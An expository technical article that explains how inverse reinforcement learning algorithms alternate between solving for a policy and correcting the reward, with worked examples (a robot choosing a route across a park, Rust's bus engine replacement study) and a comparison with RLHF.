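# How inverse reinforcement learning algorithms work: solving for behaviour, then correcting the reward

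## Rewards, policies and demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out an agent's goals from a record of its behaviour, and the methods for doing so. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total score. IRL instead takes recorded behaviour, usually that of a skilled person or machine, and looks for a reward function that would account for it. Most IRL algorithms alternate between solving for good behaviour under a guessed reward and correcting the guess.

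Kalman posed a related problem in control theory, "inverse optimal control", in 1964 and solved it for systems with a single input (McGill University lecture slides, 2024). Russell (1998) brought the idea to machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and Ng and Russell published the first algorithms in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. One application described in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) is flying a remote-controlled helicopter. Researchers used IRL to learn an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight, then used ordinary reinforcement learning on the resulting reward to teach the helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

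### Markov decision processes

Nearly all of this work models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). Adams, Cody and Beling (2022), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, list its five parts: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $P(s'|s,a)$ for the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The transition function is also called the environment's dynamics. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. A car's position and speed together might qualify as a state, but its position alone would not, because two cars at the same spot with different speeds will soon be in different places.

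A policy $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Running a policy produces a sequence of states, actions and rewards, and the return is the discounted sum of those rewards:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now.

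Chance enters through the policy and the dynamics, so the useful quantities are averages. The value function is the expected return from a given state under policy $\pi$, and the action-value function is the expected return after a given first action, with $\pi$ in charge from then on:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\, s_0=s\right], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V^\pi(s').$$

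Suppose a robot has to cross a park and can choose among three routes, with two, one and zero cells of grass. Each grass cell has a reward of $\theta$, and every other cell has a reward of zero. The trips are short, so $\gamma$ can be 1, and the routes have returns of $2\theta$, $\theta$ and 0. The robot's best route is the one with no grass if $\theta$ is negative and the one with two cells of grass if $\theta$ is positive. This problem has one unknown, whereas the helicopter reward had 24.

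### Occupancy measures and feature expectations

IRL has to compare the behaviour of two agents, the expert who supplied the recordings and the learner whose policy the algorithm computes. The standard summary for this purpose is the occupancy measure, which counts how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. In the form that *Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning* (2018) uses, it is

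$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a|s) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s\,|\,\pi).$$

The occupancy measure sums to $1/(1-\gamma)$ over all pairs. Some papers, including *Model Imitation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), multiply it by $(1-\gamma)$ so that the total is 1. It is then an ordinary probability distribution, which gives the probability that a run ends at each pair if the run has a probability of $1-\gamma$ of stopping after every step. Formulas in different papers often differ by a constant factor because of this choice.

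The occupancy measure earns its place because expected return is simply occupancy times reward, added up. To see this, write the expected reward at each time step as a sum over pairs, then swap the order of the two sums:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[G] = \sum_{t} \gamma^t \sum_{s,a} \Pr(s_t=s, a_t=a\,|\,\pi)\, r(s,a) = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a).$$

All the complications of time and chance now sit inside $\rho_\pi$, and the reward stands outside as a list of prices. Nothing about the policy gets lost on the way, either. Dividing $\rho(s,a)$ by its sum over actions in the same state gives back $\pi(a|s)$, and *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) cites the result that this is the only policy with that occupancy measure. (In states that the policy never reaches, the division is zero by zero and the policy can do anything.)

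A separate price for every state-action pair is usually too many unknowns. The classic remedy is to describe each pair by a short list of features $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_k$ and to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, $r_\theta(s,a) = \theta^\top \phi(s,a)$. The weights $\theta$ are the reward parameters. Substituting this into the formula above gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[G] = \theta^\top \mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\,\phi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

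The vector $\mu(\pi)$ holds the policy's feature expectations, the expected discounted total of each feature. One can estimate the expert's feature expectations by averaging over the recordings. In the route problem, the only feature is "this cell is grass". Suppose that in ten recorded trips the expert took the route with two grass cells once, the route with one grass cell twice and the route without grass seven times. The expert's estimated feature expectation is $(2 + 2 + 0)/10 = 0.4$ grass cells per trip, and the expert's estimated return is $0.4\,\theta$ for any value of $\theta$.

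If the learner's feature expectations equal the expert's, the two have equal expected return under every reward in the family, including the true one if the family contains it. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) builds an algorithm on this fact and shows that the learner performs nearly as well as the expert on the expert's unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward.

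Matching the whole occupancy measure would use more information than matching a few feature totals, but it is impractical in a large environment, as *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) explains. A finite set of recordings leaves most state-action pairs with a count of exactly zero, so an exact match would forbid the learner from ever visiting them, merely for lack of data. A few feature totals are much easier to estimate, but a learner can match them while acting quite unlike the expert. The same paper notes that this generally happens when the features are few and not very carefully designed.

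### The forward problem

Finding the policy with the highest expected return for a given reward is the forward problem. Its solution rests on the Bellman equation, which Adams and colleagues write for the optimal value function as

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big].$$

The equation holds because the best plan from $s$ is some first action followed by the best plan from wherever that action leads. The bracketed quantity is the optimal action-value $Q^*(s,a)$, and an optimal policy picks an action that maximises it.

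Because $V^*$ appears on both sides, the equation doesn't give the answer directly, but it can be solved by value iteration. This procedure starts with any guess at the values, computes the right-hand side for every state, uses the results as the next guess, and repeats. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ about 44 sweeps cut it a hundredfold. Value iteration works when the number of states is modest and the transition function is available. Otherwise the agent has to try actions in the environment or a simulator and estimate values from what happens, which is what people usually mean by reinforcement learning. This tends to take a great many interactions, and an IRL algorithm may need to solve the forward problem again for every reward it tries.

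### Adding entropy

Strict optimality fits real behaviour poorly. In the route problem, any negative $\theta$ makes the grass-free route the only optimal choice, so the three of the ten recorded trips that took another route have probability zero. Any positive $\theta$ does worse, because it rules out nine of the ten trips. Only $\theta = 0$ allows all ten, but it makes the routes equally good and so doesn't explain the preference for staying off the grass.

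Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning gives a more forgiving model. The entropy of a policy at a state, $H(\pi(\cdot|s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\pi(a|s)$, measures how spread out its choices are. It is zero when the agent always takes the same action and largest when all actions are equally likely. The agent now maximises expected reward plus entropy:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big( r(s_t,a_t) + H(\pi(\cdot|s_t)) \big)\right].$$

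The solution satisfies the soft Bellman equations, here in their discounted form without a time limit, as in *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020):

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a),$$

$$\pi(a|s) = \exp\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big).$$

The only change to the recursion is that the logarithm of a sum of exponentials replaces the maximum over actions. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes it as a "soft" maximum. It is always above the largest $Q$, by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. Value iteration still works because the soft update is also a contraction, meaning that each sweep brings any two guesses closer together.

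The exponential form of the policy follows from a short argument. At a single state, with the action-values held fixed, the agent wants the distribution $\pi$ that maximises $\sum_a \pi(a)\,[Q(a) - \log \pi(a)]$. Rearranging gives

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,[Q(a) - \log \pi(a)] = V - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \exp(Q - V)\big),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two coincide. So the best the agent can do is $V$, and it gets there exactly when $\pi = \exp(Q-V)$. This also accounts for the double role of the soft value that *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) points out: $V$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, and it is also the expected reward plus entropy still to come.

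With $\theta = -1$, for instance, the three routes have action-values of $-2$, $-1$ and 0. Their exponentials are 0.14, 0.37 and 1, which add up to about 1.50, so the soft-optimal policy takes the routes with probabilities of roughly 9%, 24% and 67%. The soft value is $\log 1.50 \approx 0.41$. Adding the expected reward of $-0.42$ to the entropy of 0.83 gives the same value.

Some papers multiply the entropy by a temperature $\beta$. The policy then becomes $\exp((Q-V)/\beta)$ and the soft value becomes $\beta \log \sum_a \exp(Q/\beta)$, as in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023). As $\beta$ falls towards zero, the soft maximum turns into the ordinary one and the agent becomes strictly optimal. Halving the temperature changes the policy in the same way as doubling every reward, so recorded behaviour cannot distinguish the two. It is simplest to fix $\beta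 = 1$ and let the size of $\theta$ express how consistent the expert is. With $\theta = -2$, the robot takes the grass-free route about 87% of the time.

### The inverse problem

In IRL, everything in the MDP is available except the reward. The main input is a set of demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of the expert's states and actions. Suresh's *A Primer on Inverse Reinforcement Learning* stresses that these contain no rewards. In the classical version, the algorithm also has the transition function, while later "model-free" methods only need to be able to try policies and observe the results. The designer supplies a family of candidate rewards, such as weighted sums of given features or a neural network, and an assumption about how the expert's behaviour depends on the reward, either strict optimality or a looser version of it. The algorithm outputs the candidate reward that best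 explains the demonstrations.

Many rewards can explain the same behaviour equally well. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstrations if the only assumption is that the demonstrator acts exactly optimally.

Inferring a reward can be useful even when the demonstrations already show what to do. Russell was partly interested in the reward itself, and suggested using IRL to build computational models of human and animal behaviour, where nobody can write the reward down in advance. Ng and Russell likewise proposed using it to find out what a natural system is optimising. They also proposed an engineering use, acquiring a skill from someone who has it. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of driving. Recording a good driver is easier than specifying good driving by hand, which would require a designer to list everything that matters, from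 red lights to pedestrians, and decide exactly how much more one matters than another.

Ng and Russell also argued that the reward is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task. In the route problem, someone who has learned only the policy "take the third route" does not know what to do when that route closes for repairs, but someone who has learned that grass carries a negative reward can solve the forward problem again and take the route with one grass cell. The argument assumes that the recovered reward reflects what the expert cared about, which matching the demonstrations does not guarantee.

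The main alternative is behavioural cloning, which treats the demonstrations as labelled examples and trains a model to predict the expert's action from the state, with no reward and no forward problem. It is simple and had an early success in ALVINN, a road-following system that Pomerleau presented in 1989. Its best-known weakness is that errors can compound. Supervised learning assumes that the model will face similar states in training and in use, but, as the lecture notes *Inverse RL* explain, a clone's own mistakes change which states it meets. A cloned driver that drifts towards the verge reaches a position the expert never recorded, has no good example to follow, and may drift further. Suppose that a clone has a 1% chance of erring at each step over a run of 100. On average, it spends one step in error if it always recovers at once, but about 37 if it never recovers from its first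 mistake. One remedy is to ask the expert for the right action in the states the clone actually visits, but this requires the expert to still be available.

Experiments favour the reward-based approach only in some settings. Piot, Geist and Pietquin compared IRL with learning the policy directly in 2013, and Adams and colleagues summarise the results. Learning the policy directly worked better when the true reward was complicated and the dynamics stayed fixed, because estimating a reward mostly added error. IRL did clearly better when the reward was simple or sparse, or when the experimenters altered the dynamics after training. Piot, Geist and Pietquin later found that IRL could also do better with complicated rewards if it had a good representation of the reward and of the transition function.

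## The loop step by step, with a worked example

Usually, no formula can compute a reward directly from demonstrations, because a reward affects behaviour only through planning. Finding the behaviour a particular reward implies requires solving the forward problem for that reward, so most IRL algorithms work by trial and correction.

### The template

Arora and Doshi give a template that many IRL methods fit. The version below follows theirs but puts the comparison and the stopping test on separate lines.

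```
Input:  S, A, P, γ      # the environment, without its reward
        demos           # demonstrations, or the expert's whole policy
        φ               # reward features, if the reward uses them

1  choose a family of rewards r_θ     # e.g. a weighted sum of features
2  give θ a starting value            # e.g. zero, or random numbers
3  repeat:
4      π ← solve(S, A, P, γ, r_θ)     # inner solve: the learner's policy
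5      m ← mismatch(demos, π)         # e.g. gap in feature expectations
6      if m is small enough: stop
7      θ ← update(θ, demos, π)        # outer update: correct the reward
8  return r_θ                         # and usually π as well
```

Line 1 limits the algorithm to one family of rewards. In the route problem the family is "$\theta$ per grass cell", so the loop could not reveal that the expert was really avoiding a steep slope that happens to have grass on it. The loop repeats two main steps: the inner solve (line 4) finds the learner's policy for the current reward parameters, and the outer update (line 7) changes those parameters.

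The algorithm uses the mismatch on line 5 because it cannot compute the ideal measure, which is how much worse the learner does than the expert under the expert's own reward. Arora and Doshi call the difference between the two policies' values under that reward the inverse learning error, and point out that computing it requires the true reward. Researchers can therefore use it in tests where they wrote the reward themselves, but not as a stopping rule in a real application. Counting the states where the two policies disagree would not work as a replacement, because a single wrong action in a crucial state can ruin the task.

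Line 4 generally takes most of the time. The time needed to solve an MDP is polynomial in the number of states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them. A robot with six state variables, each with ten levels, has a million states, so a loop that runs for a hundred rounds solves a million-state problem a hundred times.

### One optimisation inside another

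The same procedure can be written as a two-level optimisation problem. Let $M$ be the measure of mismatch and $\pi_\theta$ the learner's policy under reward parameters $\theta$. With an entropy term in the learner's objective, the problem is

$$\min_\theta \; M(\text{demos}, \pi_\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \, \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r_\theta(s_t,a_t) + H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\big)\right].$$

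The constraint on the right is the forward problem. It makes the upper level hard because $\theta$ affects the mismatch $M$ only indirectly, by changing the reward, which changes the policy.

Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, use the likelihood of the expert's actions as the upper-level objective:

$$\max_\theta \; L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\!\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\right].$$

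The transition probabilities also affect how likely a demonstration is, but they don't depend on $\theta$, so they drop out. What remains is very similar to behavioural cloning, which also looks for a policy that gives the expert's actions a high probability. But a clone can be any policy its model can represent, whereas $\pi_\theta$ has to be the soft-optimal policy for some reward in the family. Demonstrations in one part of the environment can therefore affect the learner's behaviour in another, through the reward and the planning based on it.

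The entropy term also keeps the problem well defined by giving each reward exactly one best policy. A strictly optimal learner in the route problem would respond only to the sign of $\theta$, so a small change in $\theta$ would almost never change the mismatch, and the algorithm would have no slope to follow.

A fixed entropy term is not always necessary. In *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) study two-level problems of this kind in which the lower level is ordinary reinforcement learning. If several policies are optimal, their method selects the one with the highest entropy. They prove that this policy is unique under their assumptions, and that the soft-optimal policy approaches it as the entropy weight shrinks to zero. Their algorithm gradually lowers that weight as it runs.

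### What distinguishes one algorithm from another

The template leaves five choices open.

| Choice | Some of the options |
|---|---|
| Form of the reward | Weighted sum of features; neural network; probability distribution over rewards |
| Measure of mismatch | Gap in return; gap in feature expectations; difference in action probabilities; likelihood of the demonstrations |
| Update rule | Linear or quadratic program; gradient step |
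| Forward solver | Value iteration; reinforcement learning from samples |
| Completeness of the inner solve | Solve (nearly) fully before each update; take only a step or a few |

Researchers have often produced a new algorithm by changing one of these and keeping most of the rest. Ziebart and colleagues' maximum entropy method uses a weighted sum of features and follows the gradient of the likelihood. Arora and Doshi describe how Wulfmeier and colleagues later replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, keeping the likelihood objective and using its known gradient to train the network's weights. Syed and colleagues started from the same model and inputs as one of Abbeel and Ng's methods, but recast the problem as a game and changed the rule for updating the weights.

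But some of these choices constrain others. A linear program requires a reward that is linear in its parameters, and a likelihood is useful only if the learner's policy gives the expert's actions nonzero probability. The last row of the table separates nested methods, which finish the inner solve before updating $\theta$, from single-loop methods, which don't.

Some methods don't use this loop. When the expert's entire policy is known and the number of states is finite, Ng and Russell's first algorithm finds a reward by solving a single linear program. The program's constraints ensure that the expert's policy is optimal for that reward, so the algorithm doesn't have to solve for a new policy and compare it with the expert's.

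### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

Economists were using the nested structure before machine learning researchers took up the problem. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. In Rust's model, Zurcher decides every month whether to keep each bus's engine or replace it. A replacement cost about $8,000 in parts and labour, while a high-mileage engine cost more to run and was more likely to fail on the road. Rust had ten years of monthly records for 104 buses and wanted to infer the costs Zurcher was weighing. These included lost passenger goodwill when a bus broke down, which the company's records did not show. In a footnote, Rust calls this the "inverse" of the usual problem in operations research, which is to derive the best replacement strategy from known costs.

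Rust first considered a model in which Zurcher is strictly optimal and mileage is all that matters. In such a model, Zurcher replaces every engine as soon as it passes a certain mileage. The records rule this out, since the mileage at replacement ranged from 82,400 to 387,300. Rust's solution was to assume that Zurcher also responded to things about each bus that the records leave out. If these hidden influences follow what statisticians call an extreme value distribution, independently for each option, the probability of each choice is

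$$\pi_\theta(a|s) = \frac{\exp Q_\theta(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp Q_\theta(s,a')}.$$

This is the soft-optimal policy again, but Rust explains its randomness differently. In his model, Zurcher always takes the best option, and his choices look random only to an observer who knows less than he does. The model requires the hidden influences on his choices to depend on the past only through the recorded state, which Rust admits is a strong assumption. An unrecorded fault that stayed with one engine for months would violate it.

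To estimate the costs, Rust used what he called a nested fixed point algorithm. An inner algorithm computes the values of keeping and replacing for the current $\theta$ by solving a version of the soft Bellman equations. An outer hill-climbing algorithm searches for the $\theta$ that makes Zurcher's recorded decisions most likely. Rust also used the records to estimate how quickly the buses accumulate mileage, which the IRL template treats as known.

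Rust ran this on an IBM PC. Solving an inner problem with 90 unknown values took about 60 seconds, and computing the likelihood and its derivatives over about 16,000 monthly observations took another 180. The inner solve took only a quarter of the time, unlike the general pattern Arora and Doshi describe. But Rust's forward problem was tiny, with a single number, the mileage, as its state and only two actions.

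The two fields developed their methods separately. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) showed that Rust's algorithm is equivalent to maximum causal entropy IRL when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Maximum causal entropy IRL was the most popular formulation of IRL in 2022, according to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Both methods have the same soft-optimal policy and gradient, and both must solve the soft Bellman equations again at every gradient step.

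### Ng and Russell's growing list of policies

The third algorithm in Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* is an early version of the loop in machine learning. It works from recorded trajectories instead of a complete policy. Fischer's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) and The Gradient both describe its steps. The learner is strictly optimal, with no entropy term, and the reward is a weighted sum of features.

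The algorithm keeps a list of candidate policies, which starts with a single arbitrary one. It estimates each policy's discounted feature totals by averaging over simulated runs. Since the reward is a weighted sum, these totals give the policy's estimated return $\hat V$ for any weights, without further simulation. The algorithm then chooses the weights that make the expert look as good as possible against the $k$ policies on the list:

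$$\max_{|\theta_j| \le 1} \; \sum_{i=1}^{k} p\big(\hat V^{\text{expert}} - \hat V^{\pi_i}\big), \qquad p(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \ge 0, \\ 2x & \text{if } x < 0. \end{cases}$$

The function $p$ counts a shortfall double, so the total falls more when a candidate beats the expert than it rises when the expert wins by the same amount. Ng and Russell chose the factor of two by rule of thumb. Without limits on the weights, the algorithm could raise the total indefinitely by scaling up the reward. Maximising the total within those limits is a linear program, which standard methods solve quickly. Finally, the algorithm solves the forward problem for the new reward, adds the resulting policy to the list and repeats the loop. The new policy is the best one for the reward chosen to favour the expert, so it is a demanding test for the next set of weights.

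In the route problem, suppose the first candidate always takes the route with two grass cells. Its return is $2\theta$ and the expert's is $0.4\,\theta$. The expert's return minus the candidate's is $-1.6\,\theta$, which is largest at the lower limit, $\theta = -1$. The best policy for that reward always avoids the grass and has a return of zero, which beats the expert's by 0.4. Adding this policy to the list lowers the objective at $\theta = -1$ from 1.6 to $1.6 - 0.8 = 0.8$, but every other permitted $\theta$ gives a lower value. The next inner solve gives the same grass-free policy, so the algorithm can stop.

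The result has the right sign, but its size comes entirely from the limits on the weights. The learner also never crosses grass, although the expert did on three trips out of ten. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the algorithm as not very practical or efficient, but an important first step.

### The route problem in full

With a soft-optimal learner, the loop can use the size of $\theta$ as well as its sign. In the route problem, the robot starts at A, where it has two actions. "Short" crosses two grass cells and reaches the goal. "Long" leads to a second decision point, R, without crossing any grass. At R, "cut" crosses one grass cell on the way to the goal and "around" crosses none. There is no discounting. The expert's ten demonstrations average 0.4 grass cells per trip.

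For the outer update, the natural rule is to lower $\theta$ when the learner crosses more grass than the expert and to raise it when the learner crosses less:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big(0.4 - \mu(\pi_\theta)\big).$$

Here $\mu(\pi_\theta)$ is the learner's average number of grass cells and $\alpha$ is the step size, which is 1 in this example. The section on noisily optimal learners shows that this rule is also the gradient step for the likelihood.

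The loop starts at $\theta = 0$, where grass makes no difference and the three routes are equally likely. A has two actions, but the robot takes "short" with a probability of only a third because "long" leads to another choice at R, and the entropy term adds value for having a choice. The soft value of R is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, while "short" has a value of zero. The learner's average is $(2+1+0)/3 = 1$ grass cell, so the update is $0.4 - 1 = -0.6$.

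The second inner solve works backwards from the goal with $\theta = -0.6$. At R, "cut" has a value of $-0.6$ and "around" has a value of 0, so

$$V(R) = \log\big(e^{-0.6} + e^{0}\big) = \log 1.549 = 0.437.$$

At A, "short" has a value of $-1.2$. "Long" earns nothing itself but leads to R, so its value is 0.437. This gives

$$V(A) = \log\big(e^{-1.2} + e^{0.437}\big) = \log 1.850 = 0.615, \qquad \pi(\text{short}|A) = e^{-1.2 - 0.615} = 0.163.$$

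The robot takes "long" with the remaining probability, 0.837. At R it takes "cut" with probability $e^{-0.6-0.437} = 0.354$, so the route with one grass cell has an overall probability of $0.837 \times 0.354 \approx 0.297$. The learner now averages $2 \times 0.163 + 0.297$, or about 0.622, grass cells. This is still too high, so the update lowers $\theta$ by another 0.222. Further rounds repeat the same calculation.

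| Round | $\theta$ | Two cells | One cell | No grass | Learner's average | Change to $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.000 | −0.600 |
| 2 | −0.600 | 0.163 | 0.297 | 0.541 | 0.622 | −0.222 |
| 3 | −0.822 | 0.118 | 0.269 | 0.613 | 0.506 | −0.106 |
| 4 | −0.928 | 0.101 | 0.255 | 0.644 | 0.456 | −0.056 |
| 5 | −0.984 | 0.092 | 0.247 | 0.661 | 0.432 | −0.032 |
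| Limit | −1.060 | 0.082 | 0.236 | 0.682 | 0.400 | 0 |
| Demonstrations | | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.400 | |

The steps shrink because the gap between the two averages shrinks. Near the limit, each round removes about 40% of the remaining error in $\theta$, and after eight updates the error is below 0.01. If the loop stopped as soon as the averages were within 0.05 of each other, it would return $-0.984$, about 7% short of the limit.

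The learner's average always rises with $\theta$, so only one value of $\theta$ gives an average of 0.4. The loop will reach it from any starting point if the step size is small enough. With a step size of 5, the loop overshoots and ends up alternating between values of $\theta$ near $-0.90$ and $-1.24$.

The final value has a simple interpretation. Since $e^{-1.060} \approx 0.35$, each additional grass cell makes a route about a third as likely.

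### Why only the average matches

At the limit, the learner crosses as much grass on average as the expert, but it chooses the routes in slightly different proportions. More rounds would not change this, because the update depends on the demonstrations only through their average of 0.4, and it is zero once the learner's average reaches that number. The expert's average would also have been 0.4 if it had taken the two-cell route twice and the grass-free route eight times, or if it had made four trips with one grass cell and six with none. With either set of demonstrations, the loop would have gone through the same values of $\theta$ as it did here.

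No reward in this family could have matched the demonstrated proportions. With one parameter, the probabilities of the three routes are always in the ratio $e^{2\theta} : e^{\theta} : 1$, so each extra grass cell divides the probability by the same factor. In the demonstrations, the first grass cell cuts the share from 0.7 to 0.2, a factor of 3.5, and the second only halves it, so no value of $\theta$ fits both. The learner's distribution has the highest entropy of all those that average 0.4 grass cells per trip, at 0.807 compared with 0.802 for the demonstrations.

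A second feature that gave the two-cell route its own parameter would fix this. The loop could then match all three shares exactly, with a reward of $\log(0.2/0.7) \approx -1.25$ for the one-cell route and $\log(0.1/0.7) \approx -1.95$ for the two-cell route. The penalty would be 1.25 for the first grass cell and only 0.69 for the second. The expert may mind the second cell less, but ten trips are far too few to tell. The one-parameter reward predicts 0.8, 2.4 and 6.8 trips on the three routes, close to the expert's 1, 2 and 7, so the extra parameter would mostly fit noise.

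### How this differs from learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, also infers a reward from people and then trains a policy on it, but it usually doesn't loop back to correct the reward. People choose the output they prefer from each pair. Developers fit a reward model to these choices, then hold it fixed while reinforcement learning trains the policy.

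The reward model doesn't need a forward solver because a comparison already contains the alternative. The standard model of a comparison makes the probability that someone prefers $x$ to $y$ depend only on the difference in their rewards:

$$\Pr(x \text{ preferred to } y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(y) - r(x)}}.$$

Suppose someone prefers the grass-free route to the one-cell route in 74 of 100 comparisons. Then $\theta$ is about $-\log(0.74/0.26) \approx -1.05$, which we can calculate without working out how a robot would plan its route across the park. A demonstration is harder to interpret because it doesn't show which routes the expert turned down, so its probability depends on every other available route. In the route problem, a trip with $n$ grass cells has probability $e^{n\theta - V(A)}$, where $V(A)$ sums over all three routes. Computing $V(A)$ is the forward problem, and its value changes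 whenever $\theta$ does.

Some versions of RLHF come closer to IRL. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues treat RLHF and IRL as two-level problems, in which the upper level adjusts the reward according to the policy it produces. In standard RLHF, training the policy cannot correct the reward model. If the policy finds outputs that score highly but people would dislike, the scores stay high unless the developers collect new comparisons and refit the reward model. In the IRL loop, the next outer update lowers the reward for any feature the learner accumulates more of than the expert does.

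## Updates when the learner is assumed strictly optimal

Several early IRL algorithms assumed a learner that always takes the best available action, with no entropy term. They can therefore use any ordinary planner as the forward solver, but the simple update from the route problem no longer works.

A strictly optimal learner crosses no grass cells when $\theta$ is negative and two when it is positive. It never matches the expert's average of 0.4, so the update $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(0.4 - \mu(\pi_\theta))$ always changes $\theta$. With a step size of $\alpha = 0.5$, the update adds 0.2 to $\theta$ whenever the learner avoids the grass and subtracts 0.8 whenever the learner crosses it.

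| Round | $\theta$ | Learner's grass cells | Change to $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.7 | 0 | +0.2 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.2 |
| 3 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.2 |
| 4 | −0.1 | 0 | +0.2 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 2 | −0.8 |
| 6 | −0.7 | 0 | +0.2 |

The parameter repeats this cycle forever. A smaller step size makes the cycle narrower but doesn't end it. Yet four solves in five avoid the grass and the fifth crosses two cells, so the policies average $2/5 = 0.4$ cells, exactly like the expert. This is no accident. Adding up the updates over $n$ rounds gives

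$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(0.4 - \mu(\pi_{\theta_i})\big) = \frac{\theta_{n+1} - \theta_1}{\alpha\, n}.$$

Since $\theta$ stays within a fixed range, the right-hand side shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. So the policies match the expert on average, even though the reward never converges.

This update is meant to reduce the amount by which the best policy's return exceeds the expert's, $\max_\pi \theta\mu(\pi) - 0.4\,\theta$. This gap equals $-0.4\,\theta$ for negative $\theta$ and $1.6\,\theta$ for positive $\theta$, so its graph is a lopsided V with its minimum at zero. The reward that minimises the gap is therefore useless, because it makes all routes equally good. One solution is to keep the policies and give up on the reward. Others are to change the objective so that zero is no longer the minimum, or to soften the learner's choices after planning.

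### Abbeel and Ng's max-margin and projection algorithms

Abbeel and Ng took the route of keeping the policies. Their max-margin algorithm needs the expert's feature expectations, $\mu_E$, and a forward solver:

1. Pick any policy $\pi_0$ and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the reward parameters under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin:
$$t = \max_{\|\theta\|_2 \le 1}\; \min_j\; \theta^\top\big(\mu_E - \mu(\pi_j)\big).$$
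3. If $t$ is at most a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$, stop and return all the policies.
4. Otherwise, solve the forward problem for this $\theta$.
5. Compute the new policy's feature expectations, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

This resembles Ng and Russell's growing list of policies, but step 2 uses only the expert's smallest margin over any policy, whereas the earlier method added up all the differences. It also limits the Euclidean length of $\theta$ instead of each weight separately, which turns the linear program into a quadratic one. A support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap, solves the same problem, with the expert's feature expectations on one side and those of the policies on the other. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the "reward" as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from every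 policy found so far, while the forward solver searches for a policy that the classifier will misclassify as the expert.

The projection algorithm replaces the quadratic program with a short formula. It keeps one point $\bar\mu$, the feature expectations of a mixture of the policies found so far, and uses the direction from there to the expert as the reward parameters:

$$\theta = \mu_E - \bar\mu.$$

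The algorithm solves the forward problem for this $\theta$, then draws a line from $\bar\mu$ to the new policy's feature expectations and moves $\bar\mu$ to the point on that line nearest $\mu_E$. It stops when the distance between $\bar\mu$ and $\mu_E$ is at most $\varepsilon$.

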